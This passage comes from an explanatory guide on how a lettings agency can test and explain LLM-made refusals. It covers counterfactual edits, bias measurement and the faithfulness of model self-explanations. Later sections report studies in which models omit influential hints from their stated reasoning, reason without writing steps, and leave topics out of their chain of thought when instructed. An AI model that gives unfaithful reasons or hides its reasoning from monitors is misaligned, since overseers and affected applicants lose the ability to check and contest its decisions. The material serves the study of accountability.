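So far the search has covered only the handbook. If the agency extends it to old tenancy files and emails, it might retrieve a note that the applicant complained about repairs in a previous flat. The applicant did not supply this note and may not know it exists.

Such a record counts as personal data used in the decision. The Court of Justice requires that people be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and the agency's software selected this note for the applicant's case. The agency should disclose the note even if removing it leaves the refusal rate unchanged, because applicants cannot correct an error in a record they don't know about. The removal test determines only whether the agency should also give the note as a reason. The GDPR entitles people to know the source of data they did not provide, so the agency should also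 say which file or email the note came from.

A search that weights names heavily can return a record about a different person with the same name, and the model may treat that person's arrears as the applicant's. The agency should match records by tenant number or date of birth before inserting them into the prompt.

The search may also return past decisions about other applicants. In the refund tests by Yao and colleagues, the recorded outcomes of similar cases were enough to change a model's answer. If removing a past case lowers the refusal rate, the agency should disclose that an earlier decision influenced this one, usually without needing to identify the other tenant.

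## Testing which changes would have altered the decision

Deleting a clause from the prompt or a passage from the handbook shows which of the agency's own texts affected the refusal. The applicant will usually care more about the application itself, and may want to know whether a higher salary, an unbroken work history or a different name would have changed the decision. The agency can find out by changing those facts in the stored file and running the case again.

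### The smallest change that alters the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactual explanations, which are statements of what the result would have been if some of the person's data had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. Ideally, the changed values are as close as possible to the real ones.

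To find the smallest change, Wachter and colleagues solve

arg min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

Here *x* is the person's data, *x′* is an altered copy, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the copy, *y′* is the desired score, and *d* measures the distance between the copy and the original. The first term grows as the copy's score moves away from the desired score, and the second grows as the copy moves away from the original. The search keeps raising *λ*, which gives the first term more weight, until the copy's score is close enough to the desired score.

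The choice of *d* determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their admission test score and their race. They then searched for what would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, a step of one grade point cost no more than a step of one test point, although grade averages have a much narrower range. The search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest

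*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short. The student with the proposed grade average of 8.4 now needed only a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

Wachter and colleagues argue that nobody has to open the model to give a counterfactual explanation, because it describes how the result depends on facts outside the model. A list of their network's 941 weights would not help a student. They are right that the recipient doesn't need the weights, but their search for the counterfactual does, because it relies on calculating from them how the score responds to a slight change in each input. A deployer with a hosted model can't do this and has to find the change by trial and error.

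### Adapting the method to a file of documents

There is no natural measure of distance between two covering letters in a rental application, and no halfway point between having an employment gap and not having one. The agency can approximate the "smallest" change by preferring edits that alter few facts, each only slightly. Since the output varies, the agency also has to use the refusal rate instead of the model's score. A workable target is an edited file *x′* for which the whole 95% interval of *R*(*x′*) lies below 50%, so that approval is clearly more likely than refusal. The agency should fix this limit before it sees any results.

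The procedure then has six steps:

1. List the facts that might have counted against the applicant, and a few that should not matter.
2. Choose a realistic replacement for each fact.
3. Edit every mention of the fact, and have a second person check that nothing else has changed.
4. Run the original and the edited files equally often, in separate calls and in alternating order.
5. Compare the refusal rates and calculate the intervals.
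6. Combine the edits that made a difference, and any that might hide each other.

The list in the first step limits what the agency can discover. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 files from each of three sets of applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggest factors to test. One suggestion was the tone of the writing, which a person looking for facts might have overlooked. When the application was written formally, two of the seven models tested had higher loan approval rates, by about 3 and 4 percentage points.

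It is easy to make an edit that contradicts the rest of the file. If the tester had raised the income on the application form in the first higher-income trial but left the old payslips in the file, the stated income would have been higher than the payslips supported, and the model could have refused the applicant for that reason. The tests below change the payslips too.

Removing the employment gap also requires filling the eight months with something. If the tester extends the previous job, the applicant appears to have stayed there longer, and if the tester starts the current job earlier, the applicant appears more settled now. The agency should try both and attribute the effect to the gap only if the two versions give similar counts. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check whether edits changed anything besides the intended attribute, and this check eliminated 42% of their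 candidates.

As with the handbook passages, replacing a fact is usually better than blanking it out. The agency's prompt tells the model to refuse if documents are missing, so deleting the employment page could itself cause a refusal. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured how much the replacement matters. They had models recommend a financial adviser to a client and name the client facts that most influenced the choice. Giving the first-named fact a very different value changed the recommendations of two Claude models about 62% of the time, compared with 53% for marking the fact as unknown. In a second task, models rated the risk of a text. Exchanging the first-named risk for a different kind of risk changed the rating 71% of the time, but rewording the same risk changed it only 31% of the time.

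Separate calls matter because a model that receives several versions together can detect that they are being compared. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, sends each version in its own call for this reason. Alternating the order protects against changes in server traffic or in the model itself, which would otherwise affect one version more than the other.

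### Results for the rental application

The counts for the refused application might look like this:

| Change to the file | Refusals in 50 runs (illustrative) | Fall in refusal rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41 | |
| income raised from 2.3 to 2.5 times the rent | 5 | 72 points (58 to 86) |
| employment gap removed | 22 | 38 points (21 to 55) |
| late payment removed | 39 | 4 points (−12 to 20) |
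| name changed | 40 | 2 points (−13 to 17) |

The intervals come from the formula that the agency used when it deleted the reliability clause. For the gap, the rates are 0.82 and 0.44, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50), or about 17 points on either side of 38. All four comparisons use the same 50 runs of the unedited case, 41 of which were refusals. If those runs happened to produce more refusals than usual, every effect in the table would be too large, so the agency should repeat the unedited case before relying on the result.

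The income shortfall and the gap are both causes, but the agency can give a counterfactual explanation that meets its target only for the income shortfall. With an income of 2.5 times the rent, the refusal rate is 10%, with an interval of about 4 to 21%, so the agency can write that the system would very probably have approved the application at that income. Without the gap, the refusal rate is 44%, with an interval of about 31 to 58%. Because that interval extends above 50%, the agency can write that the gap made refusal much more likely, but not that the applicant would have got the flat without it.

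Changing both facts together shows how they combine:

| Refusals in 50 runs (illustrative) | Gap in the file | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income 2.3 times the rent | 41 | 22 |
| Income 2.5 times the rent | 5 | 1 |

The gap adds 38 points to the refusal rate when the income is too low, but only 8 when the income meets the rule, an increase too small for 50 runs to confirm. The gap therefore appears to matter mainly for applicants who earn too little. Pawar and colleagues would call it necessary to a considerable degree, since changing it often changes the output, but hardly sufficient, since the refusal rarely remains when the income is corrected and the gap is kept. A letter that named only the gap or only the low income would omit how the gap's effect depends on income.

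The gap could still be masking an effect of the late payment, as each of the two handbook passages masked the effect of the other. Suppose that removing both the gap and the late payment gives 20 refusals, compared with 22 when only the gap is removed. The late payment then makes no detectable difference with or without the gap, although an effect of up to 20 points remains possible in either case.

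### Why the gap counted

Neither the prompt nor the handbook passages that the search returned mention employment gaps. Someone who read them all would have predicted a refusal over income, but would not have known that eight months out of work nearly doubled the likelihood of refusal. Asking the model for its general opinion would not have revealed this either. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether job candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one, and all ten leaned towards yes. A rental decision is a different task, but whatever the task, a model's opinion about people with gaps is weak evidence of how it will treat an individual applicant who has one.

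The agency can test whether the gap mattered because of the instruction to refuse anyone who "does not appear reliable overall". Deleting that instruction left 27 refusals. Suppose the tester also removes the gap, and the model refuses 23 times. The gap then raises the refusal rate by 8 points without the instruction, compared with 38 points with it. The 30-point difference has a wide interval, about 4 to 56, but it suggests that the vague wording turned the gap into a ground for refusal.

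The counts in the table still do not show how the model interpreted the gap. It might have taken eight months out of work as a sign of poor character, or as a sign that the applicant would soon lose the current job. Either interpretation would produce the same counts. Adding a permanent contract to the file should help the applicant more if the decision depends on job security, and adding a sentence about caring for a sick parent should help more if it depends on character. Testing these edits would show more precisely what the decision depends on, but not the steps between the file and the answer. Pawar and colleagues state the same limit for their own tests.

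Knowing that the decision depended on the gap is enough for most of what the applicant wants to do. The applicant can object that the agency has no rule about gaps, or can supply evidence that explains this one. The test results also support the statement about changed data that the Court of Justice thought a national court might accept. They are weaker support for the disclosure of an inference that Colorado's August draft requires. The agency can show that the gap made the model more likely to treat the applicant as unreliable, but the exact inference remains a hypothesis.

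### Effects too small for fifty runs

Changing the name reduced refusals from 41 to 40, but the interval includes a fall of 17 points, so it would be wrong to tell the applicant that the name made no difference. If another name lowered the refusal rate by that much, most people would call it discrimination.

The number of runs the agency needs for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

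where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The figure 1.96 sets the 95% level, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 82% to 62%, the agency needs about 75 runs per version. For a fall to 77%, it needs about 1,000, and for a fall to 80% about 6,000.

Measured effects of names are usually at the small end of this range. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name in any of the four models they tested, including for Indian surnames associated with caste.

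An average over thousands of applications can hide large effects on a few of them. The 2023 model gave the two names in a pair different answers in only 1,396 cases, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The name made no difference for most applicants, but it may have completely changed the answer for some borderline ones, and not always in the direction of the average. A small average effect across the agency's applicants would therefore not show that this applicant's name was irrelevant, nor would a changed answer in one file show a general bias against a group.

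Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a finding of no effect means little unless the tester states the smallest effect the test could have found. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups of names in hiring, lending and triage remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. To check that their method worked, they planted artificial differences in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. The agency can run a similar check by adding a secret instruction to a copy of the prompt, such as treating applicants from one street slightly worse, and seeing whether its test detects the effect.

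Even a clear result would be hard to interpret because, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes, a name rarely points to a single attribute. Vohra and Ravikiran add that names suggest social class as well as race, and their design could not separate the two. A tester should use several names for each group and swap names within groups as well as between them. If swaps within a group change the refusal rate as much as swaps between groups, the model is probably reacting to particular names.

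Counterfactual explanations can also mislead about protected traits by leaving them out. For some Black students in the law school data, the closest change that Wachter and colleagues found included becoming white, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. The same network scored white students, but their explanations mentioned only the test score. The absence of a trait from an explanation is therefore not evidence that the trait didn't matter.

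### Facts that change together

Changing one fact at a time shows what caused the refusal, but the results are less reliable as advice, because people can rarely change one fact about themselves without changing others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a borrower who is told to earn more. A better-paid job would raise the borrower's income but reset their length of employment to zero, and a lender that counts both might refuse again. If the borrower waits for a raise instead, a smaller increase may be enough, because their length of employment grows in the meantime.

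*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) concludes that the nearest counterfactual can be poor advice or impossible to follow, because acting on one fact has consequences for others. Advice should instead recommend actions and account for their side effects. But this requires knowing how the facts influence each other. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee that a change will succeed without knowing those relationships exactly, and offers methods for finding actions that will probably work.

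Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating facts as independent, and defended doing so for one purpose, finding errors in the file. A mistyped salary has no effect on the length of employment, so changing the salary alone is the correct test. For advice, the agency should edit the file to reflect everything that would change if the applicant acted on it. A new job would bring a higher salary, a recent start date and perhaps a probation period. If the model refuses that file 14 times in 50, compared with 5 in 50 when only the salary was changed (both figures are illustrative), the advice is still useful, but quoting the salary-only result would have overstated the advice's chance of success.

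Some edits are unrealistic even when they change only one fact. In image recognition, imperceptible changes to a picture can switch the label a model gives it, and Wachter and colleagues point out that these are mathematically the same as small counterfactuals. A search over text could likewise find that a more formal covering letter gets the application approved. That would be true of the system but useless as an explanation to someone who wants a flat, and the agency should treat the system's sensitivity to formality as a defect to repair.

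### Choosing among valid answers

Often, any one of several changes would lead to approval. If the rent is £1,000 a month, the applicant could reach the required ratio by earning £2,500 instead of £2,300, or by adding a second earner who makes £200. Applying for a flat at £920 would also work, though the applicant would then be asking for a different flat. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are short and informative but do not always exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous.

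Whoever selects the explanation therefore has some power over the applicant, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a company can use it for its own benefit. A letting agency that also sells rent guarantees could tell every refused applicant that buying one would have changed the decision, and this could be true each time. Offering several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, reduces this risk, although a long list would overwhelm the applicant and gradually reveal how the system works.

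The easiest change may also differ from the fact that counted most. Barocas and colleagues observe that the principal reasons given under US credit law identify what counted heavily against applicants, while a counterfactual shows them what to do next. The applicant cannot undo eight months out of work, so a method limited to achievable changes would leave out the gap. Yet the gap raised the refusal rate by 38 points although no written rule required this, so it is the finding the applicant has most reason to contest.

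### A true reason that gives no recourse

In research on such explanations, recourse means a change the person could make that would bring a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that an explanation can state a true reason and still provide no recourse. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family from public housing. The language model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal and cited the correct regulation. If the family spent its assets down to the limit and applied again, the housing agency would still refuse it because of the home.

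The example comes from a test of 20 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model received a request, the rules and the word "denied", and wrote an explanation of a decision it had not made. Arunkumar took the rules from seven systems, four that control access to computer resources and three that decide eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. Because these rules are exact, a program could calculate every combination of facts that was enough for a denial, and so determine whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the denial.

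Here, a reason is a set of facts that is enough for the denial and contains no superfluous fact. An explanation gives recourse if, and only if, it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason, not counting changes to the request itself. The family's denial has two reasons, the assets and the home, so an explanation has to mention both. Citing a single reason is enough only when it shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven systems, 95 to 100% of denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that would have given recourse. In the seventh, a set of permissions modelled on GitHub, the reasons shared the user's role, so citing any one of them was enough for recourse.

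Ordinary quality checks miss this failure because they test only whether an explanation gives one correct reason, while recourse requires it to give all of them. The two standards nearly coincide when a denial has only one reason. In those cases, checking whether an explanation cited a rule that had applied scored 0.93 at identifying the explanations that gave recourse, where 0.5 is guessing. For denials with several reasons, the same check scored 0.49.

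Other language models, used as judges, did little better when Arunkumar asked them whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84 to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62 at identifying recourse. When Arunkumar instead asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts in the explanation, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but the weakest of the three judges scored only 0.67.

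Stronger models gave recourse more often. The five commercial models did so in 92 to 99% of the denials with several reasons, compared with 23 to 70% for the smallest open models. With four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%. Asking three of the smaller models to tell the person exactly what to change hardly helped. When a program made the changes they proposed, the request succeeded only 17 to 21% of the time.

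Under the benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of denials with several reasons would have stood whatever the applicant did, because of facts such as citizenship or a past conviction. These shares count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. But they conflict with the advice in US credit law that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, since a person with five independent grounds for refusal who learns of only four and fixes them will be refused again.

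The lettings agency cannot apply the condition directly, because it uses a model rather than a set of rules, and no program can list the combinations of facts that are enough for a refusal. The agency can still test its advice by editing the file exactly as the letter suggests and counting how often the model still refuses. If the letter mentioned only the gap, the model would still refuse the applicant 44% of the time after the gap was removed. If the letter mentioned only the income, the model would still refuse 10% of the time after the income was raised, or 28% if the higher income came from a new job.

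These figures apply only to the model version, prompt and handbook that the agency tested. Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the hidden assumptions of such advice. An applicant may need a year to find better-paid work, and by then the provider may have retired the model. An agency that tells an applicant to earn 2.5 times the rent should therefore be prepared to have a manager honour that advice if a newer model rejects the applicant after they reach that income.

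## Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the model why it refused the rental application takes one sentence, while editing the application to find out takes hundreds of runs, and someone has to check every altered file. The model's answer is a self-explanation, a set of reasons it writes for its own decision, and it will usually sound sensible. How much it reveals about the cause of the decision depends partly on when the model writes it and on whether the agency sees all of it.

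### Before the verdict, after it and out of sight

A language model writes one token at a time, so any reasons it writes before the verdict become part of the input for the verdict and can make the word "refuse" more likely. But the input still includes the whole case file, so the verdict can also depend on items that the reasons leave out.

Reasons written after the verdict cannot have caused it. When the model is asked for its reasons, its input contains the file and the word "refuse", and it writes text that fits both. Another model or a clerk could do the same. The model's own account might still be better than theirs, because the same parameters produced both it and the verdict, but only experiments can show whether it is.

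Many current models also write a long "chain of thought" before they answer, and the deployer may never see it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of this text, while Anthropic offered the full text, a summary or neither, with neither as the default for some models. A summary can omit a sentence about the employment gap even if the original contained one.

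Even a complete chain of thought may not answer the applicant's question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took. The rental model might correctly divide the income by the rent, compare the result with 2.5 and write all of this down. The applicant would then know the steps, but not that the employment gap had made refusal more likely.

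Asking for reasons first can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites research in which asking models for an explanation made their predictions worse. If the agency adds "explain your reasoning before you decide" to its prompt, it has to measure the refusal rate again, because the 41 refusals in 50 runs came from the old prompt.

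### The reasons in the rental case

Suppose the agency goes back to those 41 refusals and asks the model, in the same conversation, for its reasons in order of importance. The question comes after the decision and so can't affect it. The table compares the answers with the results of editing the file. All figures are illustrative.

| Item in the file | Refusals in which the model names it first | Fall in the refusal rate after the edit |
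|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 33 of 41 | 4 points (−12 to 20) |
| Income shortfall | 8 of 41 | 72 points (58 to 86) |
| Employment gap | 0 of 41 | 38 points (21 to 55) |

The model most often names the item whose removal made no detectable difference. None of the 41 answers mentions the gap, although it nearly doubled the refusal rate. Chance is unlikely to explain this omission, because the 95% interval for how often the model would name the gap extends only to about 9%.

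The late payment is still a plausible answer because it is in the file and landlords often give this reason. A manager who checked the answer against the file would find nothing wrong with it.

If the agency had asked only once, after the original refusal, the model would have had about an 80% chance of giving the late payment as its reason and a 20% chance of giving the income. This variation is why *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against drawing conclusions about faithfulness from a single run. Asking 41 times shows which reason the model tends to write, but not whether that reason is faithful, because a model can repeat an unfaithful reason very consistently.

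The edited files also help check the model's explanations. When the tester removed the late payment, the model still refused 39 times in 50. Unless it invented a late payment, it would have to give a different reason for those refusals. If an edit changes the explanation but barely changes the decision, that is a good sign that the original explanation was unfaithful.

### Hints that the reasons leave out

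Real models have shown the same pattern. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. One version reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)", and another suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning argued for the wrong options on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the cues.

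In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic repeated the experiment with models that write a chain of thought. Its researchers asked each question with and without a hint and looked only at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages therefore measure how often each model reported a known cause of its answer.

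The largest of these studies, Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), is less clear on that point. Mehta ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an added note that someone was monitoring the reasoning, the overall rate was 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

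The 20.7% figure is too low to serve as a rate of faithful explanation, because it includes questions that the models answered correctly despite the hint, where there may have been no influence to report. In one example, a tag marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, and the model ignored the tag and explained the right expansion. Across the main experiment, 1,281 of 5,788 trials ended with the hinted answer, and the responses mentioned the hint in 899 of those, or 70%. That share is too high, because it includes trials in which Mehta had told the models to report any hints.

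With those instructions, every response in the main experiment mentioned the hint, but so did 150 of 220 responses to questions that contained no hint, a false-positive rate of 68%. The true rate may be lower, because software searched the responses for words such as "hint" and "notice" without a human check, so "I notice no hints" could have counted as a report of one. In a separate test, the same instructions lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%.

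Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. They said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials, which Mehta reads as evidence that they had deliberately left the hints out. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the question invites a yes, as Mehta acknowledges, and the hint was still in the conversation. A model could find it there when answering the second question even if it had missed it when answering the first.

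The agency would run into the same problem if it asked, "Did the employment gap influence your decision?" A yes would match the results of the edits, but the model might also answer yes about something irrelevant. The agency should ask the same question about a control item, such as the applicant's street name. If the model answers yes to that too, its answer about the gap can't be used as evidence.

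### Counterfactuals that the model proposes

The agency could instead ask the model what change would have led it to approve the application. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) calls the answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Its advantage over a list of reasons is that the agency can make the proposed change and see whether the model then approves the application.

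Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. In one task, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from the person's age and education. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any prediction. They then asked the model to propose a change and tested that change in a new conversation, so that the earlier prediction could not influence the result.

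When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the proposed changes worked 97% of the time on average, but many were far larger than necessary. In a similar task on house prices, o3 had to change a house's features so that its own price prediction would exceed $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That would certainly raise the price, but it reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction passes $1.5 million.

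When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models overcorrected. On the income task, most proposals were now too small, so only 36% worked. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in about 15% of cases. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed proposals failed under every wording, so unstable predictions were not the main problem.

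These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so a deployer should not assume that they do. If the rental model proposes "all rent paid on time", the agency already knows from its edits that this would hardly help. If it proposes an income of four times the rent, a spotless work history and excellent references, those changes will probably reverse the decision but be of no use to the applicant.

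The proposals can still give the tester ideas for further edits, but the agency cannot use them to cross facts off its list of things to test. In the rental case, that would have removed the employment gap from the list.

### Evidence that the reasons carry information

Other experiments are more encouraging. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and tested whether the models could report them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as between flats. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, but never showed them the weights.

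The researchers then used new choices to estimate how heavily each model actually weighed every attribute, and asked the model for the weights in separate conversations. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models without the training did little better than guessing, at 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports didn't come from general knowledge of what people like in a flat.

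When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This result is closer to the agency's situation, because nobody set out to teach its model how much an employment gap should count. The best correlation researchers have found in people, about 0.80, is only a little higher than the models' correlations after this training.

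Even so, a correlation of 0.7 across hundreds of weights is compatible with serious errors in individual weights, and an applicant needs the right answer about their own case. The choices also had five numerical attributes, whereas a rental file contains payslips, letters and references. Plunkett and colleagues did not establish how the models produced accurate reports, but this would matter little to an applicant if the reports were reliable.

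A deployer could try the same training if its provider allows it. The agency would have to measure how edits to many past applications change the model's decisions, train the model to report those effects, and test it on applications left out of the training. The model might decide differently after training, so the agency would have to measure its refusal rates again.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations without any special training. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model might decide, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation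 and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and scores 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with average scores ranging from 11% to 37%. Using the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations they wrote for users gave similar results.

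Part of this benefit does not depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. Wang's proposal to compare an explanation with what a mere narrator could have written applies well here. The models' own explanations scored higher, so they do contain some information that the other model's explanations lacked. But a model that had played no part in the decision could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

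Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 6% to 9% of cases for most of the models the researchers list, and in 13% to 15% for the two smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Misleading explanations did not generally involve protected traits, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, such explanations were no more common if the researchers changed a person's sex, race or age.

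These averages come from yes-or-no questions about short, standardised descriptions, and the score ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. The agency should therefore measure its own system, for example by asking a colleague to predict the refusal rates for the edited applications with and without the model's reasons. In the rental case, the reasons would make the predictions worse, because the colleague would expect removing the late payment to help and removing the gap to change nothing. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially, so a vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful is hard to interpret unless the vendor names the measure.

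### Decisions that need no written reasoning

A chain of thought is most informative when the model could not have reached its answer without writing it. A model can probably decide on a rental application without one, and progress in AI is making this true of more hard tasks too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

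The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached only about six minutes. Comparing an income with a threshold and judging an employment gap are much easier. The rental model could therefore decide to refuse without writing any steps, and any reasoning it did write might play little part in the decision.

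OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces a model's ability to reason without writing anything down largely to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better in this way. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

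Models are also getting better at controlling what that reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still treated their lack of control as a safeguard. By December, the institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, which is far longer than the reasoning about one rental application would be. The institute only tested models that were explicitly told to omit something, so its results don't show how often models do this without being told to.

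A deployer could give such an instruction itself. If the agency's system prompt contained the line "Do not discuss employment history in your reasoning", the employment gap could affect the decision without appearing in the model's stated reasons. Anyone who relies on those reasons therefore also needs to see the prompt.

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A deployer has some influence over whether its AI can be monitored, because it can choose a provider that returns the full chain of thought. If the gap appears in that chain of thought, the agency has something to test, but it learns very little if the gap doesn't appear.

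### Justification and cause

A deployer might object that all this demands more of a model than of a person, since people also misreport why they made a decision. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Wang points to later experiments in which researchers secretly switched what people had chosen, and the people gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made.

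The law largely accepts this. A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the stated grounds are true, lawful and sufficient, and rarely tries to reconstruct the official's thinking. On this view, a reason is a justification that the decision-maker offers and must defend, not a report of what caused the decision.

Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, applies this view to public authorities that let a model draft their decisions. EU and German law require them to give reasons, so that the person affected can challenge the decision and a court can review it. If an authority issues a draft without meaningful human involvement, Pesch argues, the model's reasons do not meet this duty, because they don't show which factors mattered. But an official who checks the draft adopts its reasons, even without changing a word. The model has then only sped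 up the decision, and the official does not have to explain how the model works.

A model might draft a refusal of a building permit on the ground that the house would stand too close to the neighbour's. The official measures the distance on the plan and confirms that it is too short. The applicant's name may have led the model to draft a refusal, but the distance is still too short, the applicant can measure it too, and a court can decide whether the rule applies.

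The experiments by Plunkett and by Mayne, Kang and their colleagues found some agreement between a model's stated reasons and those that produced its decision, so Pesch goes too far in writing that the two always differ. But an authority still has to check the draft, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a particular explanation is accurate. Other legal scholars reject the adoption argument. Pesch names Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck, who hold that an authority must disclose how an automated system weighed the different factors.

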